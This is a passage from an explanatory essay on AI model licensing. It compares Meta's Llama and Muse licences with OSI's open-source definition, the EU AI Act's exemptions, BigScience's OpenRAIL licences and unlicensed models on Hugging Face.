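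The paper calls this change "the decline of open source". A few months later, the same four staff members published Hugging Face's spring 2026 survey under the title *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*. It covers the growth of the whole platform, including the many models that their paper would call open-weight.

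## Whether a licence that restricts use can be called open source

OSI's definition requires a licence that lets anyone use the model for any purpose, so a model can fail it even if its developer publishes every part. The best-known dispute about this concerns Meta's Llama models. Meta has promoted them as open source since 2023, although it withholds their training data and limits who may use them and for what.

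### What Meta's licence restricts

Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) begins by allowing anyone who accepts its terms to use, copy, modify and redistribute the models free of charge, but later clauses limit some of these rights.

One restriction in Meta's licence denies any rights to a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the release, unless Meta grants it a separate licence, which Meta can refuse at its "sole discretion". The test applies only on the release date, so a start-up that reaches 700 million users two years later can keep using that version. The clause therefore mainly affects companies that were already very large at release. Fortune (2023) described the same clause in the Llama 2 terms as a move to lock out rivals.

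The licence also binds users to Meta's Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy, which forbids a long list of uses. Many of these are already crimes, such as fraud and human trafficking, so the ban doesn't affect honest users. But among activities that risk death or injury, Meta also lists military uses, the nuclear industry, controlled substances, and the operation of critical infrastructure, transport technology or heavy machinery. A power company therefore can't rely on the licence if it wants Llama to help run its grid, even though that purpose is lawful.

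The policy also limits modification. Users may not intentionally remove safety measures or enable functions that Meta has disabled. A researcher who fine-tunes a model to test how easily its refusals can be removed would seem to be in breach, even if the modified model is never shared outside the laboratory.

Meta's exclusion of Europeans is narrower than people often suggest, because it applies only to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Meta grants no rights in these models to individuals domiciled in the European Union or to companies with their principal place of business there. A company based in France therefore can't use them even in its New York office. The exclusion doesn't apply to end users of a product that contains such a model. Both models that Meta released as Llama 4, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal, so the exclusion covers both.

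Finally, anyone who distributes a model trained with Llama, or with Llama's output, must begin its name with "Llama".

### OSI's charge and Meta's reply

In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) objected to Meta calling Llama 2 open source. OSI was pleased that Meta had made a powerful model easier to get, and accepted that Meta might want to limit its competitors' use of it. But in OSI's view, Meta had confused open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". The size clause breaks OSI's rule against discriminating between users, and the use policy breaks its rule against excluding fields of work.

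OSI defends the second rule by arguing that nobody can know in advance what software will be good for. The Linux kernel ended up in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets, and a licence written to prevent dangerous uses could have ruled these out. OSI even objects to clauses that only require users to obey the law, because laws differ between countries and some are unjust.

A later statement, the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, is angrier. It accuses Meta of "open washing" and of trying to redefine open source for its own benefit. It also overstates the European exclusion, saying that Meta kept everyone in the EU from using the model "without explanation", when the clause covers only multimodal models and Meta had given a reason. Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* quotes a spokesperson who blamed the "unpredictable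 nature of the European regulatory environment", though that does little to justify calling the licence open.

Meta replied to OSI in October 2024, telling The Verge that there is no single definition of open-source AI and that older definitions don't capture the complexity of today's models. This is a fair point about training data, where even people committed to open source disagree, but it doesn't do much to defend the licence. OSI made its complaint more than a year before it had a definition for AI, using only the rules for software. The Llama 4 agreement covers software as well as weights, including code for running, training and fine-tuning the models. That code would fail the software definition even if there were no definition for AI.

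Meta could argue that the restrictions affect very few people. Most developers don't have 700 million users or run a power grid, and for them Llama is about as useful as an unrestricted model. On its developer site, Meta describes the terms as a permissive licence with "certain restrictions to help ensure that the models are used responsibly". That describes the use policy reasonably well but not the size clause, since a company with 800 million users is not obviously less responsible than one with 600 million.

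### Meta's terms in 2026

Meta has since changed its vocabulary, at least for its newest release. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (15 October 2026) calls the model "open-weight" throughout, and describes only a third-party app used in a demonstration as open source. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, agrees that Muse Spark Open is the strongest open model made in America, so Meta is using the new wording for a major product.

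Meta still restricts how the model can be used. It releases the weights under a new Muse Model License with "limited commercial terms", which it says let "many developers" use the model for free. Presumably the others have to pay or negotiate. The release followed two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, according to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). Meta is therefore offering a restricted model under a name that describes it accurately, which is all OSI asked for in its first statement.

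### What Hugging Face's staff have said about Llama

Hugging Face has usually avoided the dispute in its own announcements. Its launch posts for Llama 2 and Llama 3 called the models "open-access", which means only that people can obtain them. The title of its launch post for Muse Spark Open, listed as a source in *What Muse Spark Open's 816B size means for developers* (Owen, 2026), uses "open-weight". Its chief executive, Delangue, has been less careful. In 2023 he told Congress that Meta's OPT model was "open-source", although Meta had licensed the largest version for non-commercial research only.

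The clearest judgement on Llama from the company's staff appears in *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide that Osborne, Gahntz and colleagues published in August 2025. Four of the six authors were from Hugging Face: Kaffee, Trevelin, Brigitte Toussignant and Jernite, whose account was used to upload it to the platform. The other two were from the Linux Foundation and Mozilla. The guide includes a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily their employers', although MLex's *Hugging Face releases EU AI Act guide for open-source developers* (2025) presented it as the company's.

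The guide sorts general-purpose models (roughly, large models that can do many different tasks) by whether they have a free and open-source licence. It gives OLMo 2 as an example of a model that has one and Llama 3-8B as an example of a model that doesn't. The guide contains no accusation against Meta and doesn't use the word "open-washing", but it classifies Llama the same way OSI did.

Three of the same people, Trevelin, Kaffee and Jernite, had earlier written Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* (2024). It quotes the Act's description of open source, under which users can "freely access, use, modify and redistribute" a model. The guide tells developers to check their licence against this description, but does not name any licence that fails.

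### What the label changes under European law

The difference between the two models has practical consequences. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has five main duties, and an open-source licence removes three of them. According to the 2025 guide, they apply like this:

| Duty | OLMo 2 | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation up to date | Exempt | Applies |
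| Give documentation to companies that build the model into their products | Exempt | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based outside it | Exempt | Applies |
| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Applies | Applies |

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market, such as Llama 3-8B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For Meta the extra work is probably a minor expense. Its Irish subsidiary already licenses Llama 4 to European users. A small company outside Europe would gain more from the exemption.

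The exemption also does not apply to the most powerful models, which the Act treats as a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations poses this risk. The 2024 guide cites an estimate that Llama 3.1-405B, then Meta's largest model, was above that threshold. If so, Meta would have to meet the full set of duties for it, however permissive its licence.

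To qualify as open source in European law, a model must meet three conditions. The licence has to allow access, use, modification and distribution. The weights must be public, along with information about the model's architecture and use. And the provider may not charge for the model or make money from it in other ways, for example by requiring users to buy support. None of these conditions requires the provider to release the training data. A model whose developer publishes the weights under a standard software licence and summarises the data could therefore count as open source in European law but fail OSI's definition.

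The European rules on licences, however, come close to OSI's. According to the 2025 guide's summary of paragraph 83 of the European Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify as open source if it limits a model to research, imposes an acceptable-use policy or adds commercial terms. Llama's licence has both an acceptable-use policy and commercial terms.

Under paragraph 84 of the guide, however, a licence may still qualify if its restrictions are specific, proportionate and aimed at safety, and if the licensor thinks the restricted uses could seriously endanger the public, security or people's basic rights. OSI's definition has no such exception.

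Llama doesn't qualify for the exception, because the 700-million-user clause has nothing to do with safety. Even if Meta dropped that clause, the use policy might still be too broad. A ban that covers the whole nuclear industry is much harder to call specific than a ban on helping people build chemical weapons.

### The licences Hugging Face helped to write

Some of Hugging Face's staff helped to write the OpenRAIL family of "responsible AI" licences, which restrict use, so the staff can't simply object to such restrictions on principle. The licences let anyone use, adapt, sell and redistribute a model, except for listed harmful purposes. Anyone who passes on the model or an adapted version must impose at least the same restrictions on the next user.

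BigScience, the research project that Hugging Face coordinated, wrote an early licence that restricts use for BLOOM in 2022. Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, then at Hugging Face, co-wrote it. BigCode adapted the licence in 2023 for StarCoder, a model that writes code, and added a ban on using the model to produce malware.

BLOOM's licence has thirteen restrictions. Some resemble Llama's closely, while others go further:

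| | Llama 4 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | Need Meta's permission above 700 million users | No limit |
| Location | Multimodal models unavailable to people and firms based in the EU | No limit |
| Illegal uses | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Machine-written text | Users may not present it as human work | Users must state that a machine wrote it |
| Medicine | Forbids unlicensed practice | Forbids medical advice and the interpretation of test results |
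| Other fields | Forbids military, nuclear and critical-infrastructure uses, among others | Forbids uses in law enforcement, justice, immigration and asylum, such as predicting who will commit a crime |
| Names of adapted models | Must begin with "Llama" | No requirement |

Critics can fairly say that BLOOM's licence has the same fault as Llama's, even if its aims are nobler. Barring a model from asylum cases excludes a field of work, just as barring it from power stations does. OSI's argument about unforeseen uses also applies. If a clinic adapted BLOOM to explain blood tests to patients in a language that none of its doctors speak, and showed in careful trials that the explanations were accurate, the licence would still forbid it. Llama's policy would allow this use if the clinic had the right professional licences, so in medicine the "responsible" licence is the more restrictive of the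 two.

It is also unclear how much harm such clauses prevent. A licence won't deter a criminal who wants to write malware, and a model's owner can't sue over a breach until it discovers one. The restrictions probably have more effect on companies with lawyers, which tend to avoid anything a licence might forbid. That caution could be useful if it stops a company from selling software to predict crime, but it's a loss if it stops a clinic from using a model.

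Defenders of OpenRAIL argue that a developer who can foresee a serious misuse shouldn't have to choose between permitting it and keeping the model closed. In 2023 Muñoz Ferrandis argued for such licences as part of the AI Act's approach. The idea has some merit, because regulators can find a model's original developer fairly easily but not the thousands of people who adapt it, and a licence that passes on its own restrictions at least formally applies to all of them. The Commission's paragraph 84 leaves some room for this view. But it is doubtful that BLOOM's thirteen restrictions are specific and proportionate enough, and the 2025 guide lists Apache 2.0, MIT and OpenMDW, none of which restricts use, as licences likely to qualify, but not OpenRAIL.

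The stronger defence is that BigScience was honest about BLOOM's licence, saying that it was not open source by OSI's definition because it restricted use. Meta also restricted the use of Llama but advertised it as open source. The charge of open-washing therefore fits Llama but not BLOOM, even though both licences fail the same rule. The "Open" in "OpenRAIL" makes this distinction a little less clear, as does Solaiman's description of BLOOM as "fully open" on a scale that ignores licences.

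A count reported in 2024 found RAIL licences on 28% of the models on Hugging Face. Much of that share is probably due more to terms inherited from earlier models than to developers' belief in the restrictions. Stable Diffusion, a very popular image generator, was released under an OpenRAIL licence in 2022, and everyone who published an adapted version had to keep the restrictions.

### Restricted and unlicensed models on the platform

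Hugging Face hosts all of these models, and in Meta's case it has helped enforce the terms. Durner reported in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that when Llama 3.2 came out, its multimodal models had a barrier on their Hugging Face pages saying that Meta had disallowed access in the EU. Hugging Face was blocking downloads in the EU while presenting itself as a home for open source, although a platform can reasonably carry out a developer's instructions without approving of them.

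Muse Spark Open shows the same tension. The page for Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a converted copy of the model, correctly lists the licence as "muse-model-license". But Hugging Face also attaches its standard description for search engines, which mentions democratising AI "through open source and open science". The licence is easy to find for readers who know to look for it, but others will see a free download on a site devoted to open source.

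Meta's users can at least find out what they are allowed to do, whereas many models labelled "open" have no licence. Gabriel Toscano, a master's student at Duke University mentored by OSI, collected the records of about 20,000 Hugging Face models that appeared in searches for "open" or "open source". Nearly 60% of those labelled "open" had no licence, and about 23% used Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, according to the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025).

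The 60% figure is rough. Elsewhere in the same talk, Toscano put it at "about half" and warned that the searches had picked up some models that didn't belong. Toscano also described the sample as roughly 10% of the total, but Longpre and colleagues' records covered 851,000 models by August 2025, so the sample was closer to 2%. Unlicensed models received under a third of the 2025 downloads in Longpre and colleagues' sample of popular models, so the 60% figure doesn't mean that most of what people use is unlicensed.

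A missing licence is a more basic problem than a restrictive one. Copyright normally reserves all rights to the author unless the author gives some away. If the weights or code are protected, a developer who uploads a model without a licence has not given anyone clear permission to use it, even if they meant to share it freely. A cautious company may be better off with Llama, because its licence states the restrictions.

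Toscano also found that developers other than Meta add limits to open-sounding terms. Alibaba's licence for Qwen restricts products with more than 100 million active users, a far lower threshold than Meta's. DeepSeek and Grok licences include use policies, often on a separate web page that the developer can change later.

Toscano suggested that platforms such as Hugging Face require developers to choose a licence when they upload a model, and that the platforms check the choice. This would be a modest step, since Hugging Face already lets developers pick a licence from a menu. The 2024 guide calls the options "open licenses", but they include Llama's terms and OpenRAIL as well as Apache and MIT. Hugging Face could separate the licences that restrict use from those that don't with little effort and without removing any models.
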